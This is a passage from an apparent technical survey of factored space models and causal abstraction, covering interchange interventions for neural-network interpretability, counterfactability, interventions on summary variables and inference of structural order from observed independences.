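A further example shows that this is still not enough. In one model, X₂ copies X₁, and the allowed interventions set X₁. In the other, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and the allowed interventions set both to the same value. If ω matches these interventions, each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though X₁ affects X₂ in only one of them. Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the low-level states it allows onto exactly the states that the high-level one allows.

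An abstraction is *strong* if this rule yields every possible high-level intervention and the models agree on all the low-level interventions that have a counterpart. It is *constructive* if, in addition, the low-level variables (possibly with some left out) divide into non-overlapping groups, each of which determines one high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice.

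The three-particle example shows how this differs from structural independence. A high-level model with T and Z is a constructive abstraction of the model with the particles and Z. Setting the particles to 1, 1 and 0 corresponds to setting T to 2. The definition excludes setting only particle 1 to 1, because that restricts T to 1, 2 or 3, and no intervention on T does the same.

Replacing T with B breaks the abstraction. If we set particle 1 to 1, B can still be 0 or 1, so by Beckers and Halpern's rule this intervention corresponds to doing nothing at the high level. But if the particles would otherwise have been 0, 1 and 0, it changes B from 0 to 1. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this difficulty with a falling object, whose velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass still allows every combination of energies, so it too counts as doing nothing,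 although it changes both energies of an object with a given velocity and height. They resolve this by allowing only interventions that set all three variables at once, and the same restriction on the particles makes B acceptable again.

So T and B both separate the particles from the reading, but only T is a strong abstraction. Which property matters depends on the purpose. B is enough to predict the reading, but not to work out what happens when somebody changes a single particle.

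### Overlapping summaries and neural networks

Requiring separate groups rules out many natural summaries. Beckers and Halpern consider a 100 × 100 grid of black or white pixels, summarized by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Both halves include the upper-left quarter, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500, and setting either count constrains the other. This summary is an abstraction only if one always sets both counts together.

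In a factored space with one factor per pixel, the counts are two variables with overlapping histories. Each history has 5,000 pixels, and they share 2,500. Once we know the colors of the shared pixels, the histories are disjoint and the counts are independent. But this doesn't settle what it would mean to set one of the counts, since many arrangements of pixels give the same number.

Overlap is common in neural networks, where a concept is often spread over many artificial neurons that also help represent other concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Atticus Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to this case. One translates the neurons' activations into new coordinates, intervenes on those and translates back. For example, the activations a and b of two neurons can be rewritten as a + b and a − b. If both activations are 1, the new coordinates are 2 and 0. Setting the sum to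 4 and keeping the difference at 0 makes both activations 2.

Geiger and colleagues offer this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work internally in terms of understandable algorithms. The theory covers many existing methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. It does not include probability, because a trained network is normally a deterministic function of its input. The final version of their paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

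The basic experiment is an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a network takes three bits and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. A researcher suspects that it adds the first two bits and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on the base input 1, 0, 0 and on the source input 1, 1, 0. They then rerun the base input, but set the neurons thought to hold the first sum to their values from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the first sum is now 2 and the third bit is still 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1. If it does not, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the network gives correct answers on all ordinary runs.

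Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which allows degrees of agreement. One measure is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of these experiments in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. With three bits there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source inputs, so a network that matched on 60 of them would score about 94%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the interpretability of large language models as, in practice, a search for approximate abstractions.

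A high score is more informative when the map from neurons to concepts is simple. *Parasite Features* (2026) distinguishes constructive abstraction, which requires some set of neurons to pass the interchange test for every pair of inputs, from looser versions that allow the network to encode the information latently. The looser versions can find concepts that no fixed set of neurons holds. But if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can do the addition itself, and a high score is then poor evidence that the network does any addition.

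Another weakness is that somebody has to propose the high-level model. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) makes this point about both testing a trained network and interchange intervention training, which trains a network to match a chosen algorithm. *CAuSE* (2025) uses such training to produce plain-language explanations for classifiers that take several kinds of input.

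*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to find the high-level variables from low-level measurements alone. The paper proves that this is possible, up to a simple relabeling of the values, if the data satisfy an "anchor assumption". It then tests the method on synthetic data and on a small network trained on a divisibility task. One recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers expected to find. Agreement with two other concepts was 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for the negative controls. The low scores are hard to interpret because the network may have used a different strategy, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

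### Constraints that survive interventions

Like factored spaces, *causal constraints models* can include both detailed and summary variables. Blom, Bongers and Mooij proposed them in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2020). A causal constraints model is a list of equations, each with the interventions under which it still holds. The equation T = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ would hold under every intervention, because a sum can't change unless at least one of its terms does. In an ordinary structural causal model, setting T removes its equation, which allows the absurd result that T is 3 while all three particles are 0.

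This generality makes the models harder to reason with. Mooij ranks the main kinds of causal model by generality, with causal Bayesian networks at the bottom and causal constraints models at the top. Mooij's own models, which have separate nodes for variables and equations, rank just below causal constraints models. They are meant to keep most of the flexibility while allowing a graphical test for independence.

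### What each approach needs

The table compares the two approaches with the most developed accounts of summaries.

| | Factored space models | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What one has to supply | Independent factors and a formula for each variable | A causal model of each level and a map between them |
| Where the summary is | In the same probability distribution as the details | In a model of its own |
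| When a summary is adequate | When it separates the details from their effects | When interventions on it match interventions on the details |
| Summaries that nearly work | Fail the test | Can get a partial score |
| Use on trained neural networks | None published, it seems | Extensive |

A single distribution over all the variables helps with questions that mix levels, such as whether particle 1 is still informative about the reading once we know T. Causal abstraction can also answer this if we calculate T inside the low-level model, but the separate high-level model then doesn't help.

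On the other hand, a separate high-level model can be much smaller. With 30 particles and an error factor, the factored space has 2³¹ outcomes, or about 2.1 billion. The high-level model needs only 31 values for T and two for the reading. Once someone has shown that it is faithful, its users can ignore the particles.

Causal abstraction also handles summaries that are almost right better. Suppose the reading is wrong with probability 0.101 when particle 1 is 1, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Modelling this requires separate error factors for the two states of particle 1. Given T = 1, the reading now depends slightly on whether particle 1 is the one in state 1, so its history overlaps with that of the particles. T therefore fails the structural test, just as it would if the probability of 0.101 were 0.5. A measure of approximate abstraction can distinguish these two cases. I think this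 is the most serious practical weakness of factored space models, because few summaries of real gases or real networks are perfect.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using their models for interpretability and for modelling agents, but their paper does neither, and as of December 2026 nobody else seems to have published such an application. One obstacle in interpretability is finding the factors. A network's activations are normally functions of its input, so the factors have to be independent sources of variation in the input. These are easy to find when the input is three random bits, but nobody has a list of them for ordinary photographs or text. Causal abstraction doesn't need such a list, because researchers can intervene on the neurons directly. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which is impossible with the weather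 or a brain.

The closest related work may be *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), on the type of network behind most language models. It argues that large models are under strong pressure to split their model of the world into parts, because this takes exponentially fewer dimensions than representing every combination. For example, ten yes-or-no parts have 1,024 joint states, but a network that represents each part separately needs only ten dimensions. Parts that a network keeps separate would be natural candidates for factors. One would still have to check that they vary independently in the data, since it may also be convenient for a network to represent correlated things separately.

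## Interventions and counterfactuals in a factored space

Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* describes Pearl's operation do(X = x) in a structural causal model as removing the equation that determines X and fixing X at x. The other equations and the distribution of the noise stay the same. For each setting of the noise, the altered equations have exactly one solution, which is given the original solution's probability.

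In the reversal model of rain and a wet road, the road is wet if exactly one of rain and the noise variable is 1. Hosing down the road is the intervention do(wet).

| Rain | Noise | Probability | Road | Road after do(wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.63 | dry | wet |
| No | 1 | 0.07 | wet | wet |
| Yes | 0 | 0.27 | wet | wet |
| Yes | 1 | 0.03 | dry | wet |

If we only observe that the road is wet, the two middle rows remain, and the probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. The probability stays at 0.3 if we make the road wet, because all four rows remain.

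### Why a factored space has no do operator

The factors of this model's factored space are rain and the noise variable, so its four outcomes are the rows of the table. Each outcome determines whether the road is wet. After do(wet), the first row combines no rain, noise 0 and a wet road, but no outcome in the space has that combination. When van Merwijk asked in 2022 about an equivalent of "do", one reply said there is none for much the same reason, because Pearl's operator requires causally impossible worlds and a factored set contains only possible ones.

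Adding the missing outcomes would not be enough, because a factored space also doesn't record which variables act on which. A perfectly accurate barometer reads "low" in exactly the outcomes where the air pressure is low, so the reading and the pressure are the same function on the space. But lowering the pressure might bring on a storm, while pushing the needle to "low" by hand wouldn't. An operation that takes only the function as input must give the same result for both interventions. A structural causal model distinguishes the two variables by giving each its own equation. We could add a factor to the factored space for whether somebody has moved the needle, but we would have to know how barometers work to say what that factor affects.

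Huber's main thesis seems at first to offer a way out. It is that intervening is a kind of conditioning, in which one conditions on X = x and also on the values u of all the noise variables, then averages over those values:

P(· | do(X = x)) = Σᵤ P(· | X = x, U = u) · P(U = u).

The factors of a factored space are its noise variables, but this formula does not give the space a do operator, because the factors already determine X. In the first row of the table, the event "no rain, noise 0 and a wet road" has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Huber acknowledges that such probabilities can be undefined and notes that one can always use the causal model instead, but a factored space alone does not include the model's equations.

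### Interventions in spaces built from graphs

The problem of missing outcomes disappears if the space comes from a causal graph. The conversion described earlier gives a node one factor for every combination of its parents' values, so the space includes outcomes in which the node ignores its parents. In *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Mayer announced a definition of interventions in these spaces and a proof that they give the same probabilities as the original causal structure. One operation with this property sets all of a node's factors to the chosen value and leaves the other factors unchanged.

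The graph rain → wet road has the factors a (rain), b₀ (the road's response to dry weather) and b₁ (its response to rain), with the same probabilities as before. Four of the eight outcomes have a wet road.

| a | b₀ | b₁ | Probability | Given that the road is wet | After setting b₀ and b₁ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.243 | 0.71 | 0 |
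| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The probability of rain is again 0.79 after we observe a wet road and 0.3 after we make the road wet. To intervene on rain, we set only the factor a. Setting it to 1 makes the road wet with probability 0.9, the same probability as when we observe rain, because rain has no parents in this graph.

The same works for any graph without cycles. Setting all the factors of node v to x makes v equal x, whatever values its parents take. The factors of the other nodes keep their distributions, so the joint probability of the other nodes is given by Pearl's formula for do(v = x), which is the product of P(xᵤ | xₚₐ₍ᵤ₎) over every node u except v, with v held at x.

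Because the factors are independent, we could also *condition* on b₀ = b₁ = 1 and get the same distribution. The event has probability 0.09, and 0.027/0.09 = 0.3. In this space, seeing and doing therefore correspond to conditioning on two different events, "the road is wet" and "the road would be wet in any weather". This works only if the second event is possible. In the reversal model it isn't, because neither value of the noise variable makes the road wet both with and without rain.

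### Counterfactability

Garrabrant's account of counterfactuals uses the chimera function to represent a change to an outcome, rather than starting from a graph. The function takes an outcome t and replaces the values of some of its factors with their values in another outcome s. This is always well defined for a set of factors. To change any other variable X, we have to replace the values of the factors in its history, and the new value of X may not determine their new values.

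In the 2021 paper, Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value determines the value of every factor in its history. With two coins as the factors, the pair of results is counterfactable. Whether the coins match is not, because they could match as two heads or as two tails. Few variables of interest pass this test, so there is also a weaker version. X is counterfactable *relative to* W if

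U_H(X) ⊥ W | X,

where U_H(X) is the tuple of all the factors in X's history and W contains whatever we care about. Two heads and two tails would then count as interchangeable if W came out the same for both.

Garrabrant's post of November 2022 applies the idea to single events, so one value of a variable can be counterfactable when another is not. Let C be an event, and let H be the history of the variable that records whether C happens. C is counterfactable relative to W if U_H and W are structurally independent given C. To find what W would have been if C had happened, we choose any outcome c in C, replace the actual outcome's coordinates in H with those of c, and read off the value of W.

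The choice of c does not affect W. Any two choices produce hybrids that differ only in H, and both are in C because H determines whether C happens. If the hybrids had different values of W, then W would depend, within C, on a block in which some factor of H varies. The histories of U_H and W given C would then overlap, contrary to the assumption. Conversely, if the choice of c never affects W, then within C, W depends only on factors outside H, so the histories are disjoint.

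In the five-factor chain from rain to a wet road to accidents, the history of "the road is wet" is {a, b₀, b₁}. Given a wet road, an accident depends only on c₁, so "the road is wet" is counterfactable relative to accidents. It is not counterfactable relative to rain, because starting from a dry day, we could get a wet road by changing the weather or by changing how the road responds to dry weather, and it rains only in the first case.

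For a counterfactable event, intervening and conditioning give the same distribution of W, because within C, W depends only on factors outside H, and learning that C happened leaves the probabilities of those factors unchanged. The probability that a wet road leads to an accident is therefore 0.05 whether we observed that the road was wet or made it wet. Counterfactability is a demanding condition because it rules out the cases in which Pearl's operator is most useful, where intervening and conditioning give different results.

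For an event that fails the test, Garrabrant proposes first narrowing it to a counterfactable event inside it that is no later in structural time. There is always at least one, since we can fix every factor in H at its value in some outcome of C. The hard part is choosing. Garrabrant shows that two standard kinds of counterfactual are ways of making this choice:

- **Evidential counterfactuals** draw the factors in H at random from their distribution given C. Averaged over all starting points, this is the same as conditioning. If the road had been wet, it would have rained with probability 0.79.
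- **Causal counterfactuals** require a graph and fix the response of the chosen node at a constant, as in the intervention above. If the road had been wet, it would still have rained with probability 0.3.

Garrabrant thinks the evidential and causal rules are both wrong as general rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the players think alike, some of the reasoning behind one player's choice also occurs in the other. Changing this shared reasoning would change both choices, while changing one player's private reasoning would change only that player's choice. Deciding what "if I had chosen differently" should alter requires looking at how the player actually reached the decision, which neither rule does. If all the available choices are counterfactable, this problem doesn't arise, and the two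 rules recommend the same choice.

A commenter objected that the history of any real event includes almost everything that happened on Earth before it, so a counterfactable event would have to describe nearly the whole state of the world. Garrabrant replied that one can first condition on what has already happened. For example, if two prisoners conditioned on everything up to the moment they were put in separate cells, the histories of their choices would contain much less. Garrabrant also suggested using a coarser W, or treating counterfactability as a matter of degree. Treating it as a matter of degree would need a new definition, because two histories either overlap or don't.

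### Setting the sum of three particles

Setting a summary variable can leave several detailed states to choose from. In the three-particle example, setting the sum T to 1 leaves three: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Setting T to 0 or 3 fixes all three particles, so these two events are counterfactable relative to everything.

Whether the choice matters depends on what we want to know. The last section used a noisy report of whether T is at least 2. T is below 2 in all three states, so the report is wrong with the same probability in each, and T = 1 is counterfactable relative to it. We now add a sensor that reads only particle 1 and is right 90% of the time, so it reads 1 with probability 0.9 in the state (1, 0, 0) and 0.1 in the other two.

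Suppose particle 1 is normally in state 1 with probability 0.8, and each of the other two particles is in state 1 with probability 0.5. The table compares five ways of setting the sum to 1.

| How the sum becomes 1 | Probability that particle 1 is in state 1 | Probability that the sensor reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always use (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Choose each of the three states equally often | 0.33 | 0.37 |
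| Change as few particles as possible, and break ties at random | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Draw a state from the distribution given T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

In the fourth row, for example, (1, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0) half the time and (0, 1, 0) the other half. In the last row, (1, 0, 0) is four times as likely as either alternative, because particle 1 is usually in state 1. All five procedures always set the sum to 1, so the instruction "set T to 1" does not specify which one to use.

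Conditioning on T = 1 is unambiguous because the factorizing distribution gives the weights. But the last row does not by default show the effect of an intervention, because that effect depends on how the sum is lowered. Switching off particles 1 and 2 gives a different result from switching off particles 2 and 3.

### Proposals for ambiguous interventions

Structural causal models have the same difficulty. "The sum is 1" is equivalent to the disjunction "the particles are in the first state, or the second, or the third", and Pearl's structural counterfactuals do not allow disjunctions as interventions. Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* extends them with *imaging*, which shifts the probability of each possible world to worlds in which the disjunction is true. The fourth row of the table is an example, with the closeness of worlds measured by the number of particles that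 change.

Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, instead construct an altered model for each way of making the disjunction true and take a weighted average of the counterfactual's probabilities in those models. Equal weights would give the third row. Both methods give a definite answer only after someone supplies a measure of closeness or a set of weights. Huber points out that interventions on disjunctions need more structure than an ordinary acyclic causal model contains.

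*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) uses a framework that takes such information as a separate input. A *causal space* is a product space with a probability distribution and, for every set of coordinates, a rule that gives the distribution of all the coordinates after an intervention fixes those in the set. The rules must meet only two conditions: fixing no coordinates leaves the original distribution unchanged, and fixed coordinates keep their fixed values.

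These rules can contain effects that are absent from a factored space. For example, two fair coins can be independent when nobody intervenes, even though forcing the first to show heads makes the second show heads too. In a factored space, overwriting one factor never changes another. An intervention in a causal space can also draw the values it sets from a distribution. To set the sum to 1, one would choose a distribution over the three detailed states, so each of the five procedures is a separate intervention or mixture of interventions. The fourth and fifth are mixtures that depend on the original probabilities. The framework makes the choice explicit but gives no rule for making it. It defines interventions on coordinates, not on functions of them such as the sum.

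Park and colleagues also reject the view that counterfactuals have to be built from interventions. They place two worlds side by side in a product space and use a joint distribution to determine how much the worlds have in common, which can range from independence to a complete match. Their example is a student who missed a revision class and failed the exam. One can ask whether the student would have passed if somebody had forced them to attend, or if they had been observed attending. The answers can differ, for instance if students who choose to attend are more motivated. The hybrids in Garrabrant's account allow much less freedom, because they copy every factor outside the history from the actual world.

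A theory of interventions on arbitrary variables in a factored space would have to specify which detailed state an intervention produces. The factors and their probabilities don't determine this, since they are the same in all five rows of the table. It also depends on how the intervention is made, such as which particles a device can reach and which factors it leaves unchanged. One could represent the device by additional factors, as with the hand on the barometer's needle, but then each new way of changing a variable needs its own extension of the space. A general theory should also give Pearl's probabilities in spaces built from graphs, and a single answer whenever the event is counterfactable relative to the variables of interest.

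Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention would also depend on having the right factors. In the bag of bent coins, forcing the first toss to show heads doesn't change which coin it was, so the second toss still shows heads with probability 0.6. In the two-factor model where the first toss is a factor, setting it to heads raises this probability to 2/3. We can't tell the two models apart by watching the tosses, but we could by repeatedly forcing the first toss and recording the second.

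## Inferring a factored space from observed independences

The independences in the data are sometimes enough to fix an order, although watching the two tosses from the bag does not reveal which comes first. Garrabrant framed the problem of inferring an order in terms of a list of facts, which he called an *orthogonality database*. Each entry names three variables, X, Y and Z, that are functions of the possible observations, and requires X and Y either to be structurally independent given Z or not to be.

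A factored space model fits the list if its histories satisfy every entry. X comes before Y according to the list if H(Y) strictly contains H(X) in *every* model that fits. If any model fits, infinitely many do, since one can always add factors that affect nothing. If no model fits, every order follows trivially, so one has to check first that some model fits.

A set of four possible observations has 15 partitions, and so 15³ = 3,375 triples of partitions. A set of eight has 4,140 partitions and about 71 billion triples. The list can leave out any triples that the data do not settle.

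### An order from a single independence

Take the reversal model of rain and a wet road again. X is whether it rains, with P(X = 1) = 0.3, N is a noise variable with P(N = 1) = 0.1, and Y = X XOR N is whether the road is wet. Suppose an observer records only X and Y. The observer can still calculate the mismatch M = X XOR Y, which is 1 on days when the road does not match the weather. (M equals N, but the observer need not know that there is a noise variable.)

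| Condition | Probability that M = 1 |
|---|---|
| No rain (X = 0) | 0.07/0.70 = 0.1 |
| Rain (X = 1) | 0.03/0.30 = 0.1 |
| Dry road (Y = 0) | 0.03/0.66 ≈ 0.05 |
| Wet road (Y = 1) | 0.07/0.34 ≈ 0.21 |

So M is independent of X but not of Y. If the independence from X is structural, H(X) and H(M) are disjoint. Since X = Y XOR M, every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(M), so by disjointness H(Y) contains H(X). By the same argument with X and M swapped, H(Y) also contains H(M). M is not constant, so H(M) has at least one factor, which is in H(Y) but not in H(X). X is therefore strictly before Y. Garrabrant gave this proof in 2021, and it holds for models with any number of factors. The opposite order would require M to be independent of Y, but a mismatch is more than four times as likely when the road is wet.

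Garrabrant's second example extends this to a chain. Let Z be whether there is an accident, which has probability 0.01 on a dry road and 0.05 on a wet one. The list then has three independences (X ⊥ M, X ⊥ Z | Y and M ⊥ Z | Y) and three dependences (Z depends on X, Z depends on M, and Y does not determine Z). Together, these imply that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before Z.

The second half of the proof uses conditional histories. H(Y) consists of the factors of X and M. Conditioning on Y joins them into a single block, because changing X alone would change Y. X still varies within that block, so the history of Z given Y cannot contain any of the block's factors. The factors in H(Y) can therefore affect Z only by changing Y. At least one of them does affect Z, since Z depends on X. So Z responds to changes in Y, and every factor in H(Y) can affect it. Z also varies when Y is known,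 so H(Z) contains a factor outside H(Y).

One model that fits the six facts has rain and the mismatch as factors, plus a third factor with the values "no accident" (0.95), "accident" (0.01) and "accident only if the road is wet" (0.04). It has 12 points for eight possible observations. A model with eight points, whose third factor is Z XOR Y, also fits. In that model, Z XOR Y is independent of Y. For these accidents the two are dependent, so adding that dependence to the list would exclude the smaller model. The order is the same in both models.

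Garrabrant suggests that such an order can also rank concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could call it "bleen" if it is either blue and 0 or green and 1, and describe symbols by number and bleenness instead of number and color. But number and color both come before bleenness in this order, so in one sense they are the more basic concepts.

### Other models of the same data

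All of this assumes that X ⊥ M is structural, which the data do not require. At least three models give exactly the observed probabilities for rain and the road.

| Model | Factors, with the probability of "yes" | Order | Is X ⊥ M structural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain first | Rain (0.3); mismatch (0.1) | X before Y | Yes |
| Road first | Wet road (0.34); rain if the road is wet (0.79); rain if it is dry (0.05) | Y before X | No |
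| Shared storm | Storm (0.38); rain if there is a storm (0.79); wet road if there is a storm (0.9) | Neither | No |

In the shared-storm model, rain and a wet road both require a storm. The last two models have three adjustable probabilities each, and M is independent of X only for special combinations of them. Strong completeness implies that such combinations are exceptional, so an exact independence is evidence for the first model unless something has tuned the probabilities.

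We can test this when the season changes. Suppose the road is now wet half the time. If the rain-first model is right and only the chance of rain has changed, M is still independent of X. If the road-first model is right and only the chance of a wet road has changed, the road matches the weather on 95% of rainy days but only 82% of days without rain.

However, an independence that persists through many seasons is good evidence of structure only if the seasons differ in the factors that could break it. In the space built from the graph rain → wet road, M is independent of X only by accident, but changing the chance of rain does not break that independence.

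### From an order to a causal direction

In the 15 April 2025 version of *A Theory of Structural Independence*, Mayer applies the same argument to a toy case of causal discovery. V₁ and V₂ are real-valued variables in a structural causal model, which may also contain unobserved variables. V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂ in "general position", meaning that the independence holds for all noise distributions with the same events of probability zero. Mayer concludes that V₁ is an ancestor of V₂ in the causal graph. If the model has no other variables, V₁ is a direct cause of V₂.

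The first step uses the XOR proof, with addition in place of XOR. Since V₁ is the sum minus V₂, H(V₂) contains H(V₁). Mayer proves this for any group, a set with an operation that one can always undo, such as adding hours on a clock face. The 2023 thesis had already extended Garrabrant's two examples to groups.

The second step, from histories to ancestry, requires every variable in the causal model to have its own noise. Mayer states this condition in a lemma but not in the example, and the example fails without it. Suppose V₁ = C and V₂ = U − C, where C is a hidden variable and U is independent noise. Then V₁ + V₂ = U is independent of V₁ under every noise distribution, but V₁ has no effect on V₂.

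For instance, if X were the reading of a perfect rain gauge instead of the rain itself, every probability in the example would be the same. The reading would come before the wet road in structural time, even though it does not wet the road. A real gauge makes errors, and if these are independent of everything else, the reading depends on a factor that the road does not, so it no longer comes before the wet road.

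### Algebraic tests for two binary variables

Six years before Garrabrant's paper, Lee and Spekkens studied pairs of yes-or-no variables in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015). They used the whole distribution, not just its independences. In their models, independent hidden variables determine the observed variables A and B through fixed functions. Each model is a factored space model with four possible observations, although they do not use that term.

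pₐᵦ denotes the probability that A = a and B = b. Three of their models have one equation each. The table applies these equations to the rain data, where A is rain and B is the wet road.

| Model | Equation | Rain data |
|---|---|---|
| B = A XOR noise | p₀₀ · p₁₀ = p₁₁ · p₀₁ | 0.0189 and 0.0189 |
| A = B XOR noise | p₀₀ · p₀₁ = p₁₁ · p₁₀ | 0.0441 and 0.0081 |
| A and B unconnected | p₀₀ · p₁₁ = p₁₀ · p₀₁ | 0.1701 and 0.0021 |

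These equations are the independences X ⊥ M, Y ⊥ M and X ⊥ Y written out, so the two approaches agree here. The two tosses from the bag of bent coins satisfy none of the equations.

For other models, Lee and Spekkens write the observed probabilities as polynomials in the hidden ones and eliminate the hidden ones with a *Groebner basis*, which does for polynomial equations roughly what ordinary elimination does for linear ones. They then work out which solutions have hidden probabilities between 0 and 1. In the shared-storm model, the probability of no storm is

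(p₁₁ · p₀₀ − p₁₀ · p₀₁) / p₁₁.

This value must be positive, which requires p₀₀ · p₁₁ > p₁₀ · p₀₁. The rain data meet this condition and give a value of 0.62. Data in which rain made a wet road less likely would rule the model out. Independences cannot provide such a test, because the model generally has none between A, B and their XOR.

Garrabrant also pointed out that a distribution can be informative beyond its independences. A model with n two-valued factors has n adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over k possible observations has k − 1. If k − 1 is larger than n, the model can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible distributions. With two factors and four possible observations, this subset is a surface, like those the three equations describe.

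Even the whole distribution may not determine the direction. Suppose the road gets wet only when it rains, but not every time, so that Y = X AND N, where X is rain, Y is a wet road and N is noise. The only constraint on the distribution is that the road is never wet without rain. A model that starts from the wet road and adds some rainy days with a dry road can produce exactly the same distributions. The XOR example works because the noise is a function of the observed variables. With AND, we cannot tell what N was on a day without rain, so we cannot check whether N is independent of anything.

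Lee and Spekkens also prove that every model with an arrow between A and B has an observationally equivalent one in which only hidden variables affect A and B. Substituting the formula for the cause into the formula for the effect gives this second model. In the rain example, where X = R and R is a hidden variable, the substitution changes Y = X XOR N into Y = R XOR N. This removes the arrow from X to Y but leaves the factored space, its histories and therefore the structural order unchanged. This shows again that the order alone does not establish an effect of X on Y.

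Lee and Spekkens catalogued every class of equivalent models with up to four hidden bits. A search through many models with five found nothing new, but they had no proof that the catalogue is complete. The search grows quickly because each observed variable can be any of 2^(2ⁿ) functions of n bits. Before accounting for symmetries, there are about 4.3 billion pairs of functions for four bits and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for five. Computing Groebner bases is also EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases need exponential memory, and they doubted that their procedure would scale.

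### Why the inference is decidable

*A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* reports that Mayer's thesis proved that an algorithm can always determine whether an order follows from a list. To prove this, it is enough to find a size limit such that every larger model has a smaller counterpart with the same relations between histories. The following way to get such a limit may differ from the one in the thesis.

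1. **Merge factors.** Write down every history that matters for the question, and combine all the factors that belong to exactly the same ones. Each history is then a union of complete groups, so it is still the smallest set that works. With h histories, at most 2ʰ factors remain.
2. **Discard values.** Some sets of factors do not generate a given variable given an event. For each failure, keep two outcomes that prove it. Either their hybrid lies outside the event, or they agree on the set of factors but differ in the variable. Then discard every factor value that does not occur in any of these outcomes. All the old failures remain. No new ones appear, because any hybrid of the remaining outcomes was already in the original space. The histories are therefore unchanged.

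If n factors remain after merging, there are at most h · 2ⁿ failures, so each factor keeps at most 2h · 2ⁿ values. A computer can in principle check every model up to this size. If none of them violates the order, no larger model does either.

In the rain example, we need to preserve only the histories of X, Y and M. A factor in none of these histories affects nothing, so we can remove it, which leaves at most seven factors with up to 768 values each. That still allows more than 10²⁰ points, and the observation function could send each of them to any of the four observations. The proof by hand, by contrast, took a few lines. Preserving every conditional history on four observations raises the limit to about 34 million factors, because there are 25 ways to choose an event and split it in two.

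So the inference is decidable, but this kind of search is useless in practice. Garrabrant suggested searching for proofs like the one for XOR instead, but did not know whether that could be done efficiently. In a forum comment written while the decidability proof was in preparation, Mayer mentioned expecting to work on efficient inference next. No efficient algorithm seems to have appeared since, and Mayer's 2025 paper still lists causal discovery as further work.

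### Finite samples and real data

Both approaches start from exact probabilities, but real data are a sample. In the rain example, about 85 days of records are typically enough to show, at two standard errors, that mismatches are more common when the road is wet. Showing that they are equally common with and without rain is much harder. After 85 days, the margin of error on the difference between those two rates is still about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 17,000 days, or 47 years.

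The task also gets harder as the probability of rain approaches 0.5. If it is 0.45 instead of 0.3, gathering the evidence against Y ⊥ M takes about 1,100 days. At exactly 0.5, M is independent of both X and Y. No factored space fits a list with both independences, because composition rules out having them together, as it did for the fair coins and their XOR. Dropping either one makes the list consistent, but the two choices put X and Y in opposite orders, and the probabilities don't favor either order.

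An incorrect entry can cause the same problem. With 85 days of records and a 0.45 chance of rain, a standard test would usually fail to detect that M depends on Y. Treating that failure as proof of independence would produce a list that no model fits. Eight possible observations allow about 8.6 million pairs of non-constant variables, even before conditioning, so testing them all would almost certainly produce some mistakes. Garrabrant's definitions do not include models that fit approximately. It is safest to list only the best-supported facts, though this leaves more orders undecided.

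Records may also be filtered, as when a weather station logs only days on which something happened. Garrabrant proposed representing this by letting the observation function be undefined at some points of the factored space. More models then fit the data, so fewer temporal orderings follow from it.

Nobody seems to have published a program that infers factored spaces, or a test of the method on real data. The closest practical work is on causal graphs. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Al Ghothani and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problems that deterministic variables cause for methods such as the PC algorithm.

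## First extensions to infinite spaces, 2021 to 2023

Almost all the results so far assume a finite sample space. Rounding gives most measurements a finite number of possible values, but it breaks the exact relationships between variables that the theory is meant to handle. For example, 20.4 °C and 20.6 °C round to 20 °C and 21 °C, but in Fahrenheit both round to 69 °F, so the rounded Fahrenheit reading no longer determines the rounded Celsius one.

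Garrabrant was interested in infinite spaces mainly because of continuous time. An arrow in a causal graph joins a cause to its next effect, which is awkward when there is no next moment. Structural time has no such steps, so Garrabrant hoped that factored sets would be useful for understanding physics, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had described as a continuous analogue of Pearl's diagrams. Mayer argued more generally that the world is probably infinite in some respects, and wanted a theorem showing that enough data would still bring one close to the truth, much as the law of large numbers does for averages.

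### An endless sequence of coins

In 2021, Garrabrant gave two examples of what goes wrong with infinitely many factors. In both, each outcome is a set of natural numbers, and factor n records whether n is in the set. We can also think of an outcome as an infinite sequence of coin tosses, where toss n is heads if n is in the set.

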